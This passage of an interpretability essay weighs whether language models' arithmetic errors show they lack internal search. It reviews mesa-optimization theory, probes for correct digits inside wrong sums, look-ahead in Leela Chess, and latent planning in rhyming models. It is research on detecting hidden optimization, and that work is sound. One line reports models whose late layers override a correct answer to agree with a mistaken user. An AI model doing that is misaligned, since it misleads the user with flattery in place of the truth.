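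Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation too. It was the only model in which probes had significant success in the middle layers, and it was the best at detecting repeated errors. With only four models, though, this could be a coincidence.

These results are some evidence that the four models have no general-purpose checker, since such a mechanism should easily reject 5 + 8 = 16. But they also show that a network can compute something and be unable to use it where it would help. A search mechanism could have the same problem if it were in layers below those that compute the total. Premise 3 assumes that a mechanism will be connected to every task that could benefit from it, but in these models even the result of a single-digit addition wasn't connected to the judgement that depended on it.

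The experiment tested only small models, which judged solutions that someone else wrote and gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning first. Larger models may well do better, and any model that could write out the sum again before judging it could easily avoid the problem.

### When training should favour search

The theory behind internal optimizers doesn't predict that a network would search when it adds. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to optimize: training can tune rules in advance, or the network can search for a good answer when it meets a problem. Many models use far more compute in training than in running afterward, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that it is generally better to do most of the work in advance, producing "a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

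They expect search to become more attractive as a network has to deal with more varied situations. In their simple model of this, there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can do P bits of optimization in total. It costs f(x) of those bits to build a search that contributes x bits in any situation, and the remaining bits are divided evenly among the situations. Each situation then gets

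(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization, and training chooses the x that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose it takes 100 bits of training to produce one bit of search, which then applies in every situation. With 10 situations, using those 100 bits for tuned rules instead would provide 10 bits per situation, so the rules would be the better use of training. With 1,000 situations, the rules would provide only 0.1 bits per situation, while search would still provide one. In this example, search is the better use once there are more than 100 situations.

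For addition, N is effectively 1, because N counts situations that need different policies and one short procedure works for all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that needs no search, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. They argue that tuning rules in advance doesn't scale well to chess and Go, and they note that the best programs of the time used explicit search. They suggest search works well in chess and Go because the games are so varied and branch in so many directions.

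A second reason to expect search is that it can compress a complicated policy. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and a general method for solving mazes may be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. Search would not simplify addition in this way, because an exact checker for sums is roughly as complicated as an adder, and a network that searched for totals would need both the checker and a way to propose candidates.

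Search is also more likely to develop if training can reach it through small improvements. Much of a search procedure may need to be in place before it helps, but a single arithmetic heuristic can make some answers slightly more likely as soon as it appears. Penalties on computing time make search less likely too, while being able to store intermediate results makes it more likely.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that predicts people may need to model how they pursue goals, and could then reuse that machinery to pursue goals of its own. This applies strongly to language models, because most of the text they learn from was written by people, many of whom were planning or arguing for something. If training on such text produces internal search, the search seems more likely to show up in negotiation than in arithmetic.

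These hypotheses date from 2019 and are mostly about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the formula depends on what the paper calls "many questionable simplifying assumptions". They don't establish that any language model searches. But someone who expects internal search for these reasons should expect it on varied tasks with many branches, and shouldn't be surprised if a network does addition without it.

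### A copy of the evaluator for every candidate

Search may also require many of a transformer's weights. *A quick experiment on LMs' inductive biases in performing search*, a forum post, gives an argument for this that it credits to Fabien Roger, who commented on the work. To compare candidates in parallel, a network has to compute a value for each one and then pick the highest. Different candidates can't go through the same weights at a single token position, so the network would need a separate copy of the evaluating circuit for each candidate.

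Checking ten candidate totals would therefore require ten copies of a circuit for checking sums. An exact check takes about as much computation as an addition, so the network would be storing the equivalent of ten adders when one could compute the total.

A search needs fewer weights when the candidates are spread across the text, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. A network choosing among moves listed in a prompt could evaluate each move at its own position and compare the results at the end. The prompt for a sum doesn't list the possible totals, so it doesn't provide a position for evaluating each one.

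The post describes a small test of this idea on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, both now far out of date. Each problem listed pairs such as (2, [3, 2, 1]), and the models had to choose the pair with the highest value. A pair's value is the digit in the list at the position given by the first number, counting from zero, so (2, [3, 2, 1]) has a value of 1.

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo both did best when they could write out their reasoning. Without it, GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't do the task whether the instructions came before or after the pairs. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, so that it could compute each value as the pair appeared, but it couldn't do the task when they came last.

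This fits Roger's argument, but when the instructions came last, GPT-4-turbo also did nearly as badly at computing the value of just one pair. The difficulty may therefore have been in remembering and evaluating a pair rather than in comparing several. The experiment took a day, the prompts weren't tuned, and the post says the experiment doesn't provide much evidence. A commenter found the same advantage from putting instructions first on a different task, though, in which GPT-3.5-turbo had to apply a permutation repeatedly.

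The argument about copies doesn't depend on this experiment. It implies that a wide search at one position would take a lot of the network's resources, but it doesn't rule out comparing two or three candidates, especially if they are easy to evaluate. Addition is still a poor place to look for even a small search, because a network that can evaluate a total exactly could have computed it with about the same resources.

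### An optimizer made largely of heuristics

The argument so far treats search as a distinct mechanism that a network either applies to sums or doesn't. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from a research training programme in the winter of 2022, argues that a network will probably have a messy collection of heuristics with some features of search, rather than a separate search module.

Its main analogy is a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search a tree of possible moves and relies on intuitions formed over years of slower searching. The chosen move approximates what a search would find, although little or no search takes place in that second.

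The post gives several reasons to expect neural networks to use compressed heuristics. Most tasks don't need a textbook search algorithm, and a network that could do only one step of search per layer would probably do better with heuristics. A network also can't run the same layer repeatedly within a pass, so to search it would have to store similar machinery in many layers. Another reason is that networks can pack many computations into the same set of neurons.

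The post also makes testable predictions. One is that a network trained on small knapsack problems won't rediscover dynamic programming, the standard exact method. In a knapsack problem, the solver has to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, and dynamic programming builds up the best result from those for smaller limits. Another prediction is that GPT-3 would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm can play both.

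If this view is right, heuristics in the arithmetic circuits are very weak evidence about whether the network is an optimizer, because an optimizer would also look like a collection of heuristics. There would also be no single mechanism to expect in arithmetic, so premise 3 would have nothing to apply to.

A network that used different search-like heuristics for each task would have no general-purpose internal search, in the strict sense of one mechanism that serves many tasks. The conclusion of the argument from arithmetic could then be true, but it would offer little reassurance, because the network might still plan well enough to be dangerous.

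Several replies to the post challenged its reasons. One commenter argued that a network that can pack many computations into the same neurons has room to repeat parts of a search in every layer, particularly if that search helps with many kinds of tasks. A reply defending the post said that copying layers still seemed unlikely to be the most efficient use of space, but that this was very uncertain. The same commenter expected a network with enough layers to learn dynamic programming for small knapsack problems. The response was that such a finding would change the view taken in the post "quite a bit".

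Another commenter agreed that networks won't contain a textbook tree search but expected them to have general problem-solving circuits that many other parts of the network could use. This may be the most plausible form of general-purpose internal search. Those defending the post had no firm answer to it and only asked for more concrete predictions.

Other replies cite research on transformers that learn from examples in their prompt. According to one commenter, a 12-layer transformer matched the results of training a small network on the same examples for 5,000 steps. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesize that the architecture is biased towards running a learned optimization process within a forward pass. The copying argument suggests the opposite, but the two could be compatible, since it might be easy for a network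 to improve one internal prediction layer by layer and hard for it to compare many separate candidates. Fitting a prediction to examples is a much narrower ability than searching for plans, so these findings don't establish general-purpose search.

*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a project to look for search in small transformers, lists possible ways to solve mazes, such as looking for bottlenecks that every route must pass through. It also reports that a recurrent network, which can apply the same weights repeatedly, seems to solve loop-free mazes by filling in the dead ends until only the route remains. The post argues against expecting such a clean, repeated procedure in ordinary transformers, but says that its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

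### Would a general mechanism repair repeated errors?

The best defence of premise 3 is that, although search is a bad way to add, a truly general mechanism should still detect the network's repeated mistakes and do something about them. Hubinger and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that an internal optimizer can adjust immediately to situations its training never covered. Close carry errors occur in predictable places, and a simple test would expose them. If a network can search for good solutions to unfamiliar problems, it seems strange that it wouldn't find a way to correct these errors.

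The defence is partly convincing, but it works only if the network has some sign that its answers are wrong. Researchers who collect thousands of answers can see the errors repeat. A model in one conversation has no record of the carries it missed in others, and its weights don't change while people use it. Training does provide this feedback, but it will favour a repair only if mistakes on such sums are common enough to matter and the repair doesn't make the model worse at other tasks.

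The network would also need a check that makes errors on different sums than its adder does. Suppose it had three adders, each wrong on 10% of sums, and used any answer that at least two of them gave. If their errors were independent, at least two would be right 97.2% of the time. But adders that read the same misaligned digits would produce the same wrong total. The network would also have to give up space for the two extra adders.

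According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models can often correct a mistake once someone has identified it, even though they struggle to find it themselves. If a model kept giving the same wrong total after a user had pointed out the faulty column, and had plenty of space to write out a check, that would be stronger evidence that it lacked a general way to solve problems than the error people usually cite. That error is a wrong answer to a long sum, given once, with no feedback and no request to check it.

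## Checking for a correct computation behind a wrong answer

A network can work out the right answer and still give a wrong one, contrary to what the argument from arithmetic assumes. Each layer adds to what the earlier layers produced, so a middle layer can strongly favour the right answer and later layers can outweigh it. The right answer can also appear too late to be useful, as it did in the small models that could add 5 and 8 but accepted 16 as the total. Or the network may have all the parts of the right answer but combine them incorrectly.

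To check whether a model computed the correct answer but didn't give it, researchers can train a probe to predict the correct answer instead of the model's answer. They can also use the logit lens, which applies the network's output stage directly to the activity after a middle layer. This shows which answer the network would give if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens involves no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to solve the problem itself. Neither method shows that the network uses the answer it reveals, so researchers still need patching or ablation to test that.

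### The right digit inside a wrong sum

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for correct totals inside Gemma 2 2B IT, a small Google model that reads one digit per token. They gave it 319,972 sums with totals below 1,000, and it got 3,329 (about 1%) wrong. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, which the model writes first, so the probes targeted that digit.

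The researchers picked 800 sums, balanced between those the model got right and those it got wrong, and used 70% of them to train the probes and the rest to test them. The probes read the model's activity at the equals sign, just before it writes the hundreds digit. In the last layers, the best probes predicted the true digit more than 90% of the time. Other probes predicted the digit the model was about to write with similar accuracy. A probe that detected only the model's own answer would have matched the true digit about half the time. The results were similar for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

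The probes seem to depend on something the network computes, rather than adding the two numbers themselves. Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on layer 5, where they could read each digit of the two numbers with between 88% and 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to predict the total there too, but they could do so reliably only in much deeper layers.

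Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes "refine partial, noisy information" about the total than that they read a finished answer. For example, the network might have several rough estimates of a carry, like the noisy carry in Qwen3-4B, and give too much weight to the worst of them. A probe trained on hundreds of the network's own mistakes could learn better weights and get the digit right, even though no part of the network had computed that digit.

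The same activity shows whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Most of the researchers' error detectors were right more than 90% of the time, and the best reached about 95%. Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems if the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model reasoned in prose, the best detector was 72% accurate.

Gemma's activity therefore contains the sign of error that a general repair mechanism would need, but a detector with 95% accuracy would still mostly flag correct answers, because so few answers are wrong in normal use. Out of 10,000 sums, about 100 would be wrong. A detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch 95 of those errors, but it would also flag 495 correct answers. The sign also appears only in the later layers, which leaves little of the forward pass in which to act on it.

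Sun and colleagues tried to use the detector to correct mistakes in word problems. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model do the sum again. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 correct steps alone. Telling it that the step was "definitely wrong" worked slightly less well.

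So a probe could usually find the right digit, but the model rarely produced it on a second try. The researchers didn't edit the model's activity, so they didn't test whether the information the probes read could have changed the answer. The patching of month questions in Llama-3.1-8B is stronger evidence on this point, because after patching the model itself often produced the correct total.

### An adder with a missing step

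Sometimes there is no right answer to find. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a network with a single layer to add five-digit numbers and worked out most of its method. To write the thousands digit, for example, it combines three pieces of information, each from a different attention head:

- the sum of the digits in the thousands column, ignoring any carry
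- whether the hundreds column carries, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither
- whether the tens column carries

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the network has memorized the right digit for each, but they didn't test this directly.

The method handles 45 + 55 = 100 but not 445 + 555 = 1000. In the first sum, the network writes 1 as the hundreds digit because the tens add up to 9 and the units carry. In the second, the hundreds and the tens both add up to 9, so the thousands digit depends on the units, and the network doesn't use digits that far to the right. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would fail on long carries like this, and then confirmed it.

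Neither a probe nor a readout could recover the correct digit from that step, because the information that determines the digit never gets there. It would be correct to infer from these errors that the network had no general algorithm for addition.

A larger network can learn the missing step. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports on 46 small models, most with two or three layers, that were given extra practice on long carries. Extra practice hadn't been enough with only one layer, but 29 of these models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

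The accurate addition models treat a column that sums to 9 as undecided until the columns to its right determine whether it carries, so they can handle long carries such as the one in 555 + 448 = 1003. Quirke and colleagues checked this by patching in four of the models. Changing only the carry that decided a digit changed that digit, while similar patches that left the carry the same had no such effect.

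They also found a weakness in the usual way of looking for circuits, which is to remove components one at a time and note which removals cause errors. They had used this method to map one model that could both add and subtract. When they kept only the components on the map, the model retained 89% of its accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. The map had missed about ten components that do much the same job, because the model could still work without any one of them. Restoring these components raised both subtraction figures to at least 94%.

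An algorithm can therefore be present even if no single removal disrupts it. This is a reason for caution about studies that look for search and don't find it. However, these models are tiny, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large language models add the same way.

### How Leela looks ahead

The clearest example of a network that works out a good answer and then gives a bad one is the neural network in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess engine that combines the network with an external search program. The network's policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of winning. Researchers can study the network without the search program, so that it has to choose a move in one forward pass, and it still plays very well.

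In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network considers future moves or relies only on what the current position looks like. They used a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it represents about a particular square.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong, and also those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not need look-ahead. That left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 while it is still deciding about the knight.

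Jenner and colleagues first tested this by patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activity for one square at a time from the changed position into the original one. In layer 10, copying the activity for the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no special role in the puzzle, even the one with the largest effect reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

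They also found an attention head that moves information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Each attention head assigns a weight to each pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million of these weights. Setting one weight in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights had much less effect.

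Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. "Knight heads", for instance, connect squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from passing on information from that move's destination. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network seems to use the matching heads to work out what the third move would achieve.

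A simple probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't finding the move by itself.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead on difficult puzzles. They are less informative about how it plays in general, because the puzzle selection favoured sacrifices and the results were weaker on puzzles where the opponent's reply was on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues also distinguish look-ahead from search. They followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with others.

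Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, partly filled this gap. In 609 puzzles that had an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low.

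### Solutions lost in the last layers

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined those failures with a layer-by-layer readout. Leela rescales its activity after every layer, so they kept the rescaling and removed only what the later layers would have added. The resulting moves make sense as chess. Playing the top move from the first layer's readout gave an Elo rating of 609, compared with 1,670 for the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

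The readout showed that Leela often has the winning move as its first choice in a middle layer and then plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles where this happens "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela had to fail the puzzle. To make sure the full network could follow the winning line, they also required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

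In one forgotten puzzle, White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen on c8. The sacrifice had a probability of 62% after layer 12 and 54% after layer 13, but only 29% in the final output, which gave 64% to a capture on a7. Yet the value head gave White a 100% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.3% after the capture.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela chose. These ratings don't necessarily conflict with Leela's choice, because each comes from a separate forward pass with the new position already on the board. They show that Leela can recognize the better position when given it as input, but not that the ratings were available when it chose the move.

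The right move might have ranked first in a middle layer by luck or through a simple rule, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Removing the single attention weight again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

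They also tested whether the forgotten solution itself depended on this pathway, using puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move was still top in the second-last layer. Removing the one attention weight knocked the right move off the top in 29.9% of these puzzles. That is a large effect for one weight, but the right move stayed on top in the other 70%, so it must have had other support there. That support may come partly from other look-ahead pathways and partly from simpler rules.

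### A learned preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and about three quarters of the forgotten moves give check. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which in chess means protecting the king and avoiding threats.

To measure this, they used scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that rates features such as the safety of each king. Leela's early and middle layers tended to favour moves that created threats against the opponent. Later layers shifted towards moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

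They then tried to reverse this shift. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate which change to the activity in layer 13 would make Leela do more to reduce its opponent's threats, and pushed the activity in the opposite direction. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, pushing in random directions had much less effect than pushing in this one.

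On that general set, steering raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. It corrected Leela's answers on 519 puzzles but made Leela fail 129 that it had previously solved. Steering worked on 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set, and on 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela hadn't solved at any layer.

That last figure suggests that some of the improvement did not come from recovering lost solutions. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so making Leela play more boldly should help even when no layer had the answer. Still, the success rate was nearly twice as high when a middle layer had already found the right move, which is hard to explain by boldness alone. The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safety often outweighs a solution the network has found, but 71.7% probably overstates how often this is the whole explanation.

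Training on the forgotten puzzles would have rewarded the right moves. Leela's policy head learns to match the results of the external search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. They think these positions probably never came up in training. A preference for safety is useful in most games, and the last layer makes Leela much stronger overall, but the same preference does harm in a few unusual positions.

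At least in Leela, a wrong output doesn't show that the look-ahead algorithm is missing. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Someone who saw only Leela's moves on these puzzles could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the network can't look ahead even one step.

### From Leela to language models

Leela is very different from a language model. It plays one game, and it learned by imitating the results of a search program, so its training directly rewarded anything that could approximate search in a single pass. A language model learns mostly from text, and choosing the next word may rarely require anything like search. Jenner and colleagues say their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

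Some evidence suggests that late layers in language models can override a correct answer. According to Sandmann and colleagues, other researchers have found cases in which middle layers contain the right answer but the final output follows false examples in the prompt or agrees with a mistaken user. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether this also happens when a model works out the answer by an algorithm, as in mathematics.

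If later layers can hide a solution, someone who believes in internal search could explain away any wrong answer by saying that the solution was present but hidden. Researchers could test this explanation in Leela because they had already found look-ahead in puzzles the network solved, and they could repeat the same tests on the ones it failed. The one-layer adder shows that the explanation can also be false, because that network lacked a step it needed. The possibility of an override is therefore not evidence of search in a language model that gets a sum wrong.

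Probe results need similar caution, since probes can detect information that a network never uses. Cruz gives an example from Leela, where probes could detect the opponent's future moves but patching didn't provide conclusive evidence that this information affected Leela's choice. The case for look-ahead to the third move is much stronger because removing or replacing the relevant activity changed the output. There is no such causal evidence for the correct digits found in Gemma. These digits make a wrong total weaker evidence that the model had no information about the right one, but they don't show that it had finished the sum.

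Even in chess, the evidence supports something much narrower than general-purpose internal search. Cruz found that Leela uses similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests some generality within the game. But the most important attention head in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that just moved was less important in other kinds of puzzle. Leela also takes a chess position as input but no goal, because training built the goal of winning into its weights.

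## Looking for planning in tasks other than arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. A model that adds by shortcuts like this can still plan in other tasks. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the sum, also traced the same model writing a rhyming couplet. They found that it often picks the rhyme before it starts the line, rather than looking for one only at the end.

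### A rhyme picked in advance

The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of the intermediate word "like" by promoting features for comparisons.

To test this, the researchers changed the features at the line break and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green"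 injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Steering at other positions in the carrot couplet had no effect, so later passes seem to get the plan from the line break.

The 70% figure measures how well an injected word controls the line, not how often Haiku plans without intervention. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning a word in advance.

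It is less clear whether this is search. Two candidate words were active and the network used one of them, which resembles a very small search. But both words could have become active because they rhyme with "grab it", and the network could have used the more strongly active one without comparing a line ending in "rabbit" with a line ending in "habit".

### Two conditions for latent planning

A probe that can read a future word from a network's activity isn't enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. They say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

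- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word at a later position.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". That could be forward planning, but it probably isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

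Hanna and Ameisen used this standard to recheck an earlier claim. Probes of the model's activity at the end of a prompt could often predict which animal the model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. They then replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to another animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, so the model was mostly not using the information the probes had detected at that position.

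Their own tests used the Qwen-3 family of open models, mainly five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). In one task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It had to choose between "a" and "an" before naming the profession. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

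In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely. When the researchers switched such features off, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was needed. In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The middle-sized models therefore seem to have part of the mechanism, but they often fail to activate it.

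The "accountant" features promote the word "an" mostly through other features, including some that select the article. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. This is good evidence of planning, rather than of features that just happen to push directly towards "an", though the plan covers only two words.

### The right number with the wrong verb

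Another task combines planning with arithmetic. In the prompt, there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and the model has to continue from "Now there". It needs the result of 5 − 4, which is 1, before it can choose "is" over "are".

The 8B and larger models always chose the right verb. The 0.6B and 1.7B models failed when the answer was 1, and the 4B model scored just below chance. The paper's main text places the failure below 14B, but its detailed results show no errors at 8B. Yet every model could do the subtraction, since they all produced the right number every time they were given the right verb. The small models nearly always produced it after the wrong verb too, as in "there are 1 dog".

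This is the opposite of what the argument from arithmetic implies. The small models do the sum correctly but fail to plan one word ahead. They may not work out the answer until they have to write it, which would be too late to affect the verb. Something similar happened with the small models that could add 5 and 8 but accepted 16 as the total. Timing may not fully explain the failure, though, since Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming number even in models that did poorly.

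### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Haiku's couplets don't show how common this kind of planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." It rhymed as well as Haiku did, but they found no sign of a plan. Features that favoured "habit" had no causal effect until the model was about to write that word. Some features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined then to produce it.

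The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, a feature for "sort" was active before the first line of code, which began with the name of the list, "digits". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model started the line differently, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests. In other examples, the earliest planning feature was in the first layer, where very little computation has been done, so it may reflect an association with a word in the prompt more than a plan. The model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

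Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets, using 985 first lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. To change its plan, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good evidence of forward planning.

However, they found little backward planning. They took the line the model had written while they steered it towards the new rhyme, and the line it had written normally, and removed the last word from each. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, the steered line should have made that rhyme easier to reach. But when they steered the model again, it was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. The larger models seem to represent the rhyme early, write most of the line without using it, and retrieve it near the end. In a small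 minority of couplets, these models did plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models from 1B to 32B parameters. They found forward and backward planning in all of them, though it was weaker in the smaller ones. They took the average difference in activity between first lines with two different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", and added it at the end of a new first line. In one example, this changed Gemma 2 9B's output from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

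The test for backward planning was to delete the first line and the last word of the second line, then have the model fill in the missing word. With the first line gone, only the wording of the second line could lead the model to the original rhyme. All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. The method also worked on lines written under steering, so the first line's topic is unlikely to explain the result.

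Both studies tested the Qwen-3 models, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The tests may instead differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues could detect even a slight tendency to write towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the wording helped when they were already pushing the model hard towards the new rhyme, so a slight tendency could easily have made no difference. They also acknowledge that their search for rhyme features missed many.

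In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) raise a further difficulty about where researchers intervene. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing the activity there could change the second line's ending even if the model only looked back at that word when it needed a rhyme. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no rhyme of its own.

Probes trained to predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break did well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. But replacing that activity with activity from a different couplet had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the other couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. Replacing the activity of just five attention heads had most of the same effect.

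Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about which models store a rhyme there, as Haiku does. Size alone can't explain which models do this, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't seem to use the line break in this way. There is good evidence that many models anticipate a rhyme in some form, but only a few have been shown to keep a separate plan for it.

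### How far a single pass can look ahead

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, designed a task that requires the model to work through a sequence of steps, whereas a rhyme only requires it to remember a target. The task used a graph with several branches of equal length leading out from a central point. The input listed the connections between points, the start, and a target at the end of one branch, and the model had to name the first point on the branch leading to that target. All the branches look the same from the centre, so the model can do better than guessing only by tracing the connections.

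A transformer with eight layers learned to solve this task when it required up to three steps of lookahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because to reach a given depth a model only had to do detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches.

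The limit seems to come largely from training. Models trained only on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems learned a method that also worked on eight. Earlier research found that small transformers could handle at least 15 steps if their training also included easier problems. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the steps, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

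So a language model can carry out a short plan in one pass, but this isn't necessarily search. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the start. Each point on that path has only one predecessor, so tracing it backwards doesn't require comparing options.

Other evidence suggests that models usually plan only a short way ahead when they don't write out steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that models have a "myopic planning horizon" while they write out their reasoning. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that the horizon depends on the task. They also found that models keep some information about unused correct continuations. A search would need to keep such alternatives, but a model could keep them without comparing them.

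### Two abilities that come apart

Neuropsychologists have long had to judge whether two abilities depend on the same system. If a patient with brain damage fails at one task but does well at another, the tasks might rely on different systems, or the first might just be harder, so that mild damage to a single system would affect it first. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes the difficulty explanation much less likely, because the two tasks can't each be harder than the other. This pair of cases is called a double dissociation, and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice did much to set out its logic.

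Memory is a classic example. Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington studied a patient, K.F., who could repeat back only a couple of digits but could still form lasting memories. Another patient, H.M., could repeat back a normal number of digits but formed almost no new lasting memories.

Language models seem to show a similar pair of cases. Haiku adds by shortcuts but plans its rhymes, while the small Qwen-3 models subtract correctly but don't plan their verbs. The Qwen-3 results make it harder to argue that planning and exact arithmetic develop in a fixed order. Haiku's results alone could be explained by rhyming being easier than exact addition, so that a model might learn to plan before it learned to add properly.

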